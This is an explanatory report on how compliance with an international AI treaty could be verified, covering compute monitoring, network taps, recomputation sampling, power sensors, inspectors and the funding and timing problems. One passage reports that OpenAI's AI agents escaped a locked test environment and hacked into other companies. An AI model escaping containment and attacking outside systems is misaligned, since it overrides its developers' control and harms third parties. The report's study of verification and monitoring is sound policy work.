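# Verification before an AI treaty: which comes first, the tools or the agreement?

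## What is verification, and why do plans for an AI treaty require it first?

In international affairs, verification means finding out whether another party is keeping an agreement, with enough confidence to act on the answer. Most of what is known about it comes from arms control. States that promised to limit their missiles or keep their nuclear reactors peaceful did not trust each other's word, so over several decades they developed inspections, reporting rules and overhead surveillance. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has been studying whether something similar could work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

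No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build. Many proposals for such a treaty require that each state be able to check on the others before any of them signs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that a treaty might include for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Before releasing one widely, a developer would have to test how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk was unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and test again. A stricter rule would also require the developer to stop all further work on the model in the meantime. A government that signs will want to know whether developers in the other country actually ran the tests or stopped work.

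Some rules are easier to check than others. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) contrasts a parent checking whether a child has brushed its teeth with a state checking whether a nuclear-armed rival is honouring a treaty. The parent can more or less look, but the rival keeps much of its conduct secret and may disguise the rest. Harack places AI near the difficult end of this scale.

### Why restraint by one side can backfire

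Baker and colleagues consider a country that worries about AI systems helping terrorists obtain such weapons, and is the only one to make its developers take care. Its own systems become safer, but terrorists can still use less safe ones built elsewhere. The country faces much the same hazard as before, and its AI industry is weaker. If the other countries are its military rivals, it has also given them an advantage.

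An agreement that only one side keeps can leave that side worse off than no agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues liken the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to one state, A. Its rival faces the same choices and values.

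| | Rival holds back | Rival races ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races ahead** | 4 | 1 |

With no agreement, both sides race and A gets 1. If both hold back, A gets 3, which is the reason to want a treaty. But if A complies and the rival secretly cheats, A gets 0. Without checks, A has to expect the rival to cheat, because the rival gets 4 by cheating and only 3 by complying.

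Suppose A has a probability *p* of catching a breach early enough to start racing again, so that both sides fall back to 1. A cheating rival can then expect 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. That drops below 3 once *p* passes one third, so fairly patchy detection would be enough to deter cheating. If the prize for successful cheating rises from 4 to 40, the rival can expect 40 − 39*p*, and A has to catch about 95 per cent of breaches. How good verification must be therefore depends on how much a cheat could gain, and with frontier AI that could be a great deal. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

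A weakness of this argument is that it assumes racing alone is the best outcome for the racer. A government convinced that the next AI systems might escape everyone's control, including its own, would not give that outcome a 4, and might hold back whatever its rival did.

In a May 2025 interview reported by the Catholic News Agency (2025), Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked J.D. Vance, the US vice president, whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He did not mention verification, which is meant to let each country check whether the other has paused.

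Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he can see full restraint only in a world where "truly reliable verification" is possible. Similarly, Anthropic said in its June essay that it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Amodei was more pessimistic in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. He argued that authoritarian countries would keep going and that there is no meaningful way to enforce a stop.

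Both men have a stake in the answer. A company in the race gives up little by promising to stop once everyone else provably has, and a government that wants to win can always cite its rival as a reason to continue. Their remarks are good evidence of the reason leaders give for not pausing, but weaker evidence that those leaders would pause if that reason no longer applied.

### Who checks what

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start from compute, which means either the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models or the amount of calculation those chips do. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, take up very little space, whereas thousands of specialised chips need a building and a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, which includes training frontier models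 but excludes smaller projects.

The party that makes a claim about its own AI activity is the *prover*, and the party that checks the claim is the *verifier*. Both terms come from computer security. If China tells the United States that a data centre near Shanghai spent March running a chatbot for customers, China is the prover and the United States is the verifier. If the United States makes a claim about a data centre in Texas, the roles are reversed. American and Soviet officials checked on each other directly during the Cold War, but the verifier can also be a third party, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with nuclear agreements that have many members.

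*Monitoring* is collecting the data that the verifier relies on. For example, a meter can record how much power a data centre draws. Verification begins when someone compares the readings with the work that the prover reported and decides whether the two are consistent.

*Declared compute* is the chips and data centres that a party has reported to the others, and *undeclared compute* is whatever it has left out. At a declared data centre, the verifier has to check that the reported work is what ran, that it obeys the rules, and that nothing else ran alongside it. The verifier first has to find an undeclared data centre, which could be a hall of chips in a disused mine. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will pick whichever route carries the lowest risk of discovery, so a verification scheme is only about as good as its weakest part.

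To look for the mine, a state can use its *national technical means*, such as satellites and intercepted signals. These are its own ways of watching another country without that country's cooperation. A satellite photograph might reveal a large new building with its own power station, but it will not show what the chips inside are calculating. Harack and colleagues therefore think such methods are useful for learning broadly what AI activity a rival is engaged in, such as its investment in chips and power, but of limited use for learning whether particular computations follow a rule.

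The verifier needs the prover's help for that, in the form of devices or people inside the prover's data centres. This is awkward because the data centres also hold the prover's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its algorithms and perhaps its military secrets. A tool for a treaty between rivals has to show that a rule is being followed without revealing any of this, even to an intelligence service that is trying hard to get it.

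### Detecting, judging and responding

People often use the word "verification" for three separate jobs. One is detection, such as noticing that the meters at a declared data centre show a third more power use than its reported work would explain.

Someone then has to judge what the gap means, which can be harder than noticing it. The meter may be faulty, or the estimate of normal power use may be wrong. A customer who rents the chips may have broken the rules without the owner's knowledge, or the owner may have broken them without the government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier escalate in steps: ask for an explanation, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive access, and only then demand a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty. The parties can agree in advance to treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach, so that a state can't avoid judgement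 by refusing.

Response is what the other parties do once they conclude that one party has broken the treaty. They might resume their own AI development, impose sanctions, cut off the supply of chips or, in the extreme case, attack. In nuclear practice, the IAEA looks for breaches and refers apparent ones to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council, but the states decide how to respond.

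Better tools help with detection and, up to a point, with judgement, but they do not make anybody respond to a breach. In the arithmetic above, detection discouraged cheating only because A went back to racing as soon as it knew. If A had caught every breach and done nothing, the rival would still have received its payoff of 4. Amodei's complaint in his essay was about enforcement, which measurement tools cannot provide. His company's later essay comes closer to the full list when it says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

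### Reasoning backwards from an agreement

A roadmap, in the sense that matters here, is a plan that starts from a desired outcome and reasons back to the steps needed first. Let the outcome be a treaty, in force by January 2033, that regulates what large data centres compute. Working backwards gives a chain of four steps:

1. **Agreement in force, January 2033.** Legislatures have to ratify the treaty first, which might take a year.
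2. **Signature, January 2032.** Governments will not sign until they trust the checks.
3. **Tested tools, end of 2031.** Engineers from both sides must by then have built the devices and tried to defeat them.
4. **Research, from the end of 2026.** Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort.

Only the five-year figure comes from a source; the other intervals are illustrative. On this schedule, work on verification comes first and has to start about now, rather than being a detail for diplomats to settle near the end of a negotiation. Harack and colleagues also write more loosely of "a few years", so the schedule may have some slack. Anthropic, by contrast, fears there is too little time. Earlier verification regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987,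 took decades of building infrastructure and trust, and the company does not expect to have that long.

Some AI agreements don't need most of this long chain. Harack and colleagues think that states could already verify a deal to pool resources for a common project and, with political limits, one to share knowledge of AI risks. The chain applies to agreements that restrict what states do inside their own data centres, such as a pause or a rule that developers must test their models before release.

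Someone also has to pay for the research, and the most obvious source of demand for treaty-verification tools is a treaty. The ordering problem is that states wait for reliable verification before they will sign an agreement, while the people who could build or fund the tools wait for an agreement to create the demand. Proposed solutions include starting research programmes before the demand exists, finding other customers who would pay for the same tools for their own reasons, taking steps that one state can take alone, and having rivals work together in stages.

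## Why might neither the treaty nor the tools come first?

An engineer building a device today to check compliance with an AI treaty has no buyer, no treaty text specifying what the device must prove, and no way to test it in a rival's data centre. A signed treaty would solve all three problems, but governments want to see a working device before they sign. This creates three loops, in funding, specification and access, some of which are much harder to escape than others.

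### No buyer, no text, no test site

The most familiar loop involves funding. In an August 2026 report on automating AI research, IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) observed that most of the promising verification technologies did not yet have working prototypes. It judged the work too far from commercialisation for industry to manage alone.

Ordinary computer security is unlikely to fill the gap. Banks and cloud customers also want proof of what a machine has been running, but they can usually trust somebody. A bank that rents chips may distrust the cloud company and still trust the firm that designed the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty verifier has to allow for the designer, manufacturer, cloud company and user all colluding on their government's orders. Several of the experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally plan for.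 As of early 2025, most of the research problems specific to the treaty case were getting little or no work.

A builder's view of the specification loop appears in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post from a hardware engineering firm with a pilot verification system. Amodo gives examples of claims that a data centre might have to prove:

- its chips only run finished models and do not train new ones
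- the model it is running is a specific one that has passed certain tests
- a training run follows agreed code and data

The firm asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools would serve several of them and others only one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a tool of the narrow kind. Engineers would connect 128 chips to each other at high speed but throttle their link to the outside world. The link could still carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would help show that the chips were not part of a large training run, but it would not show which model they were serving. A firm that spent two years perfecting this tool would have built the wrong one if the treaty turned out to be about safety tests.

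Engineers could not judge whether a device is good enough from the treaty's general aim alone. They also need answers to the questions Daley (2026) raises in *Proving the Negative*: how large an undeclared training run the system must catch, with what probability and how quickly, and how it should count a run that a developer has spread over several sites.

There are decent ways round this loop. In *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, a 2026 Center for Humane Technology interview, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security argues that builders don't need a consensus on what to govern and should have the technology ready for when one arrives. Baker and colleagues give a technical reason why this could work. Checking different rules involves much of the same groundwork, because the verifier has to establish which models, data and code a data centre used before testing them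 against any rule.

To work out the remaining requirements, IFP suggests mock agreements. Organisers would ask companies and governments what sort of deal they might one day want, give competing teams small clusters of chips, and pay prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. Researchers from the prospective parties are also starting to work on the question. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and European researchers, examines how to turn broad governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. Builders can probably guess a treaty's requirements well enough to start, so the need for a specification seems to be the weakest of the circular dependencies between the treaty and the tools.

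Access to foreign data centres is harder to get than a practice site at home. IFP estimates that a single state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions, but money will not buy a visit to a working data centre in Shenzhen. China also has little reason to install a device that only American engineers have tried to break, or to trust its readings from a data centre in Texas.

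Scher and Thiergart see a similar difficulty in building a data centre that both sides trust, where a verifier could rerun samples of the other side's work. Each side would need to be confident that none of the many companies in the chip supply chain had planted a weakness in the hardware. Gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration.

Collaborators have been scarce. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people planned verification work and concluded that a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. The paper by Shih and colleagues has Chinese co-authors, which suggests that this is changing, though a joint test would take much more cooperation than a joint paper. Scientists from rival states have worked together before a treaty existed. Daley cites an expert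 group that developed and tested ideas later used to verify the nuclear test ban, but its work took two decades. A government can fund research or draft a specimen treaty on its own, but it needs its rival's consent for access.

### How good must the tools be before a state signs?

A small model with purely illustrative numbers shows why a government might refuse to sign a treaty it would like to work.

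Suppose a state is considering a treaty that limits frontier AI. The state gains *B* if both sides comply and loses *L* if its rival cheats without being caught in time. The rival tries to cheat with probability *x*, and verification detects the attempt in time with probability *q*. If the rival is caught in time, the treaty collapses and both sides return to where they started, which counts as zero.

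| What happens | Probability | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Rival complies | 1 − *x* | *B* |
| Rival cheats, detected in time | *xq* | 0 |
| Rival cheats, not detected in time | *x*(1 − *q*) | −*L* |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up, signing is worth

(1 − *x*)*B* − *x*(1 − *q*)*L*.

Suppose *B* is 10, *L* is 100 and *x* is 0.3. The expression becomes 7 − 30(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* exceeds about 0.77. If the tools catch half of all breaches, signing is worth −8 and the state stays out. If they catch nine in ten, signing is worth +4.

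Only breaches caught in time count towards *q*. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) counts a warning as early only if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. Daley likewise writes that if inspectors discover a forbidden model after its developer has trained and copied it, the discovery "provides information, not a warning". A system that catches 95 per cent of breaches, but half of those too late, has a *q* of less than 0.5. Because a cheat will choose the weakest point, a system that would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared data centres but only 40 per cent at hidden ones has a *q* of 0.4.

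The calculation so far has kept *x* fixed, which is too pessimistic because better detection also deters cheating. Suppose that *x* is 0.3 when there are no checks and falls in a straight line to zero as detection becomes certain, so that *x* = 0.3(1 − *q*). Signing is then worthwhile once *q* passes about 0.47, when *x* is roughly 0.16. Signing can therefore be worthwhile with much weaker tools than the simpler calculation suggested. Any estimate of how steeply *x* falls is a guess about the rival's intentions, and two officials in the same ministry could disagree about it.

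This is why engineers can't decide by themselves what counts as good enough. They can estimate *q*, but the other three numbers are judgements about the future and about the rival. Daley's example is the 1963 attempt to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the US government wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a finding from seismology, and the two sides never agreed on a complete ban.

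In the model, the ordering problem can also sustain itself. When *q* is low, states don't sign, and so *q* stays low, while a high *q* leads to a treaty that funds maintenance of the tools. Either situation could last indefinitely. To move from the first to the second, somebody has to pay for tools before the treaty exists.

### Who has a reason to pay?

Suppose, again for illustration, that adequate tools would cost $200 million to develop, that there is a 5 per cent chance states will one day want a treaty that needs them, and that the treaty would be worth $100 billion to the world.

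A company that sells the tools might capture 0.1 per cent of that value, or $100 million, if the treaty comes about. With a 5 per cent chance of a treaty, its expected revenue is $5 million against a cost of $200 million, so it stays out. It would stay out even if the treaty were certain, because $100 million is still less than the cost.

A government that counts the whole benefit sees a 5 per cent chance of a treaty worth $100 billion. The expected benefit is $5 billion, 25 times the cost, so the government should pay. It would still break even if the chance of a treaty were only 0.2 per cent, or if the treaty were worth only $4 billion.

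The most questionable assumption is that a treaty will follow whenever states want one and the tools exist. Cankaya reports that the Berkeley workshop produced no clear consensus on how much ready-made tools would change leaders' decisions. If other obstacles would prevent nine in ten such treaties, the expected benefit falls to $500 million, still more than the tools cost.

The funding loop constrains vendors much more than governments, because a vendor needs a customer. A government can act without waiting for anyone else, even if there is only a small chance that it will want the treaty. Yet Tim Fist of IFP says in the Center for Humane Technology interview that fewer than 50 people work on verification engineering.

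One explanation is that every government would prefer another to pay for the tools. A state that enjoys 30 per cent of the treaty's benefits expects $1.5 billion from the tools, so it would gain by paying for all of them, but it would gain more if a rival or a philanthropist paid. A state with 1 per cent of the benefits expects only $50 million, too little to justify paying for the tools alone. Something similar happens between departments of the same government. Cankaya calls verification an "orphaned problem", which many influential people have noticed but none has taken charge of. IFP found no organisation with a mandate to ensure the tools can be deployed if countries need them soon.

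Governments also disagree about the danger. An official who puts the chance of wanting a treaty at one in a thousand expects a benefit of $100 million from the project and will turn it down. It is hard to prove her wrong. Even IFP, which supports building the tools, concedes that the risks of automated AI research are difficult to measure and that the case for those risks rests more on qualitative arguments. Another official may think that slowing AI would mainly delay new medicines and economic growth, so that both the treaty and the tools have negative value.

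Political attention is also short-lived. The tools have to be paid for from this year's budget, while any benefit comes years later, probably under a different government. Ministers who fund tools that nobody ends up needing have to explain the failure, but they will seldom be blamed for the lack of a treaty if they fund nothing.

These reasons explain why governments don't pay, but none of them would prevent a government from paying. In that sense, the funding loop is much weaker for a state than it first appears.

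### When the tools take longer than the opening

Even if a government decides to pay for the tools, it may be too late. Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the tools, then having world-class attackers try to break them, and only then manufacturing them at scale. Doubling the budget may speed up each stage, but manufacturing would still have to wait until the attackers had tested the design.

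According to Fist, even if a design for a verifiable chip were ready now, its makers would have to finalise it a year before production began, and would then need at least another year to make enough chips to account for most of the world's compute. That adds up to at least two years, but many people at the leading AI companies were telling him that they expected AI able to build its own successors within 18 months. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips, and two to five for new chips with stronger security. AI may well speed up designing the devices and trying to break their security, since this is largely work at a computer, but it will do less to speed up making the devices and installing them in data centres.

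Political openings tend to follow frightening events, and they can be short. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation, sometimes between rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a milder series of events in 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. By the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to support international *pacing* (deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it).

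Suppose the tools take two years to build and the opening after a shock lasts one year. If the shock comes in January 2029, the opening closes in January 2030.

| Work begins | Tools ready | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | January 2029 | Ready when the opening begins |
| January 2028 | January 2030 | Ready just as it closes |
| January 2029, after the shock | January 2031 | A year too late |

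A government that waits for the shock before starting will miss the opening, no matter how much it then spends. To be ready in time, it has to start at least a year before the shock, without knowing when it will come.

In the investment model, if the 5 per cent chance of wanting a treaty is spread evenly over ten years, it comes to 0.5 per cent a year. If missing an opening means losing the treaty, each year's delay in starting work has an expected cost of $500 million, two and a half times the full cost of the tools.

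A shock might also change how good the tools have to be. If it frightens governments enough to triple *B* in the signing model, from 10 to 30, the required *q* drops from 0.77 to 0.30, and fairly rough tools would be enough. But governments could equally learn from the shock how much a successful cheat would gain. If *L* triples too, the threshold returns to 0.77, because only the ratio of *B* to *L* matters. An AI system that escapes its developer's control might therefore improve the prospects of a treaty more than a demonstration of what AI can do in war.

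Some people deny that the time needed to develop verification tools is an obstacle. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send human inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. None of this requires new technology, and the two countries could develop more sophisticated checks during the slowdown. Scher and Thiergart agree that greater access can often substitute for technology that doesn't yet exist, and they think a government that made developing the tools a priority could have minimal versions of many of them within months.

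Inspections expose a state's secrets, and the harm from that exposure, *C*, reduces the value of signing. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of breaches in time, signing under the original numbers would be worth 4 − *C*. The AI Frontiers commentary contends that *C* is small, since rival states can already steal much of what the inspectors would see. Daley is more worried, arguing that the analysis that exposes a forbidden training run can also reveal how a laboratory works and how fast a country could mobilise its chips, so *C* may rise along with *q*. A government that puts *C* above 4 will refuse the inspectors and wait for tools that reveal less.

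Lead time therefore rules out only some treaties. A deal that limits a few dangerous activities and protects each side's secrets needs tools that nobody can produce within a year of a shock. A cruder deal, with inspectors on site or data centres switched off, is possible much sooner if governments are frightened enough to accept it. It could also allow time to develop the tools that a better deal would need. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and suggests that the tests might catch up if an international agreement slowed progress at the frontier.

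## What can be verified now, and what still has to be built?

Human inspectors could start work soon after two governments struck a deal, while verification tools that protect each side's secrets would take longer to develop. The drawbacks of relying on inspectors depend on what the treaty requires them to check.

Suppose a treaty lets a data centre near Shanghai run a chatbot that has passed agreed safety tests, but forbids the centre to train a new model. The United States will want to know that the answers customers receive come from this chatbot, and that the chatbot passed the tests. It will also want to know that the data centre isn't also training a model, and that China has no large stock of chips elsewhere.

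### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, which they call layers, for checking such claims. They think states could eventually develop each one far enough to verify a treaty on its own. Three of the methods rely on hardware and three on people.

Many AI chips already contain security features that could help verify a treaty. Secure boot stops a machine from starting software that lacks an approved signature. Confidential computing runs a job in a part of the machine that even the machine's owner can't read, and can produce a signed statement of which program is running. Chips could also log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this method could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error.

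Chip-based verification is difficult because the verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025) proposes combining today's separate chip security features into a complete system, with tamper-evident cameras and logs of who enters the data center. The individual features are common in commercial use, but a version that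 would satisfy a rival state is still a research project.

A *network tap* is a separate device that copies or fingerprints the data passing between machines in a data centre. The verifier can compare this traffic with the work the prover declared. Taps are a mature product in other industries. Cankaya notes that the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic. But the exchange did not have to protect its taps from a hostile government. Engineers could add some treaty versions of the tap to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware around the chip.

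Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as electric power. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which the verifier reruns some of the declared work to confirm that it is genuine, then estimates how much power all the declared work should have used.

An experiment from November 2026 suggests that sensors may reveal more than this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. He fitted a detector using only permitted activity (idling and running finished models) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of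 three seconds.

The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is tolerable for one chip, but 100,000 separately monitored chips would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A treaty system would therefore have to combine readings or wait for repeated alarms before anyone investigated. The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the recording is corrupt, the detector can miss training without giving any sign that something is wrong. The result is still encouraging, because Scher and Thiergart had expected it to be hard to identify a chip's activity from measurements such as power use. But it comes from a laboratory test with five disguises, and a state would have others to choose from.

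The three methods that rely on people are closest to ready. A whistleblower programme gives employees a confidential way to report violations and a reason to use it. Inspectors can interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. Better lie detectors might help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept signals and break into computers. None of these methods requires new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to hide an AI project.

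A secret project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each person in a forbidden project has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 95 per cent with 300 people and 26 per cent with 30. Verification methods that rely on people could therefore become weaker as AI takes over more of AI development, because a secret project would need fewer people.

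Using several methods together helps if they fail for different reasons. Three methods that each miss 40 per cent of breaches would together miss only 6.4 per cent if their failures were unrelated. But taps and sensors both depend on someone guarding the building and checking the equipment. A failure of physical security could defeat both at once, though a whistleblower could still report the breach.

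### Declaring, fingerprinting and recomputing

Several people building verification tools in 2026 favour a design that combines network taps with *recomputation checks*, in which a verifier reruns a random sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. The design appeals to them because the verifier can check what a data centre did without reading all its data.

The design relies on a standard cryptographic tool called a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single letter of the data gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash. The prover can therefore give the verifier a hash without revealing the data, and can't later swap in different data without the verifier noticing.

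In Cankaya's version, a conversation with the Shanghai chatbot would go through these steps:

1. Guards and inspectors make sure that data can enter or leave a group of chips only through cables fitted with taps.
2. A customer's question arrives, and the chatbot's answer goes back along the same cable. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes to both governments.
3. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, it knows that the tap hasn't sent out any secrets.
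4. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which is its declaration of what work the hashes represent.
5. At some later date, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes and asks to have the work behind them checked.
6. The prover feeds the data into a small, sealed cluster of computers inside its own data centre. These computers confirm that the data match the hashes, then run the declared model on the declared question again.
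7. If the answer comes out the same and the work was permitted, the cluster releases little more than a confirmation.

The prover has to commit itself before it knows which pieces of work the verifier will choose, like a taxpayer who has to file all her receipts before the auditor announces which ones to examine.

Neither side needs to trust the other's chips. Cankaya proposes putting at least three sets of computers in the sealed cluster, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the sets receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the cluster unless their outputs match. The sets share only simple parts that both sides can inspect, such as a fibre splitter, which is little more than fused strands of glass that send the same light to two places.

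*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap. Every network message carries some technical fields with more or less arbitrary values, which a cheat could use to smuggle information out. The device overwrites those fields with random numbers. Both governments contribute to each number, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can control the outcome.

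One large gap in the design is that it does not directly stop secret work. This type of tap only makes it hard to get the results out of the building. Builders want to address this by wiping the chips' memory from time to time. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the verifier sends a long series of random numbers and later asks for them back. The prover can return them all only if it has filled its memory with them, which leaves no room for anything else. Amodo wants the wipe to take minutes. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, but hours for their built-in drives.

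Training a model is also harder to monitor than running a chatbot. Chips that train a model together exchange so much data that engineers would have to either draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap much faster connections inside it. Cankaya lists the speed of those connections among the unsolved engineering problems, along with installing the taps securely and powering them.

### Why a few hundred checks could be enough

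Rerunning everything would require a second data centre as large as the first, but rerunning a small random sample can reveal a fairly small amount of cheating.

Suppose the prover divides its declared work into segments and has lied about 1 per cent of them. A randomly chosen segment has a 99 per cent chance of being honest. If the verifier checks 300 segments, the chance that all of them are honest is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The chance of catching at least one lie is therefore

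1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300. A sample of 300 works about as well for a hundred million segments as for a hundred thousand. What matters is the share that is false:

| Share of segments falsely declared | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Almost 100 per cent | 29 |
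| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent | 2,995 |

In a data centre with 100,000 equally busy chips, 1 per cent of the work equals the full-time use of 1,000 chips, and 0.1 per cent equals that of 100 chips. Whether it matters if a verifier misses the smaller amount depends on how much a cheat could do with 100 chips. Repeated checks also make detection more likely. A verifier who makes 300 checks every month for a year has a 97 per cent chance of catching a prover who lies about one segment in a thousand.

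These figures assume that segments are chosen at random after the prover has fixed its record, and that the record is complete. Sampling can only test work that left a trace at the taps, so 300 clean results can't rule out a second data centre in another province. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, another technical note, Amodo Design therefore treats completeness and correctness as separate goals for the verifier.

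The calculation also assumes that recomputation exposes every false segment it tests. If it exposes only half of them, the chance of detection with 300 checks drops from 95 to 78 per cent. The segments must also be similar in size. If some involve much more computation than others, the verifier should sample in proportion to the computation, or it could miss a few very large false segments.

The arithmetic also depends on honest work always passing, which is hard to guarantee. AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding errors. If one honest segment in a thousand fails to reproduce, a batch of 300 checks has a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. With monthly batches, an honest government would face three or four false accusations a year.

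Cankaya cites a system called Verde, which gets identical results from several models of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the arithmetic. He still expects some unexplained mismatches, from stray hardware errors or faulty software, and wants the two sides to agree beforehand how to investigate them. If a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the 95 per cent figure is a much weaker deterrent.

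### What the pilots have tested

Amodo Design is building a pilot of the tap-and-recompute system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using network taps and a recomputation method called DiFR. The firm is also working on separate parts of the system, including hashing, power analysis and memory wipes.

Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed with racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the verification tools, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is valuable because a company that sells a security device has a reason to set itself easy tests.

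Amodo Design's post about both projects reports no detection rates for either. The pilots show that engineers can assemble the equipment and that someone is trying to break it, but not yet how often a determined cheat would evade detection. A single rack is also much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and neither pilot tests what would happen if inspectors from a rival country had to install the equipment.

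Zero-knowledge proofs, an alternative to the sealed cluster, have also been advancing. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on *pacing*. Cankaya's backup plan is to replace the sealed cluster with them if they become practical. A proof about one response would not account for the rest of the chips' time, so the verifier would still need taps or sensors to show that nothing else was running.

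### Some rules are much easier to check than others

In a July 2025 Oxford Martin report, Harack and colleagues examine which kinds of agreement states could verify under unfavourable conditions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too.

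Harack and colleagues conclude that many agreements are verifiable without speculative advances in technology. They describe a scheme with two main parts for verifying rules on what data centres compute. States would install simple, purpose-built verification devices in data centres. They would also build a separate data centre, which both sides would inspect and could then use for confidential checks.

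Their outlook is worse for some other agreements. Even after five years of serious effort, the same period they allow for data-centre rules, their rating for a joint system to detect and respond to AI emergencies rises only from "no" to "maybe". Their rating for detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited", because the weapons are mobile and armies do not want rivals examining them. A treaty on training frontier models is therefore a more realistic aim than one on how drones choose their targets.

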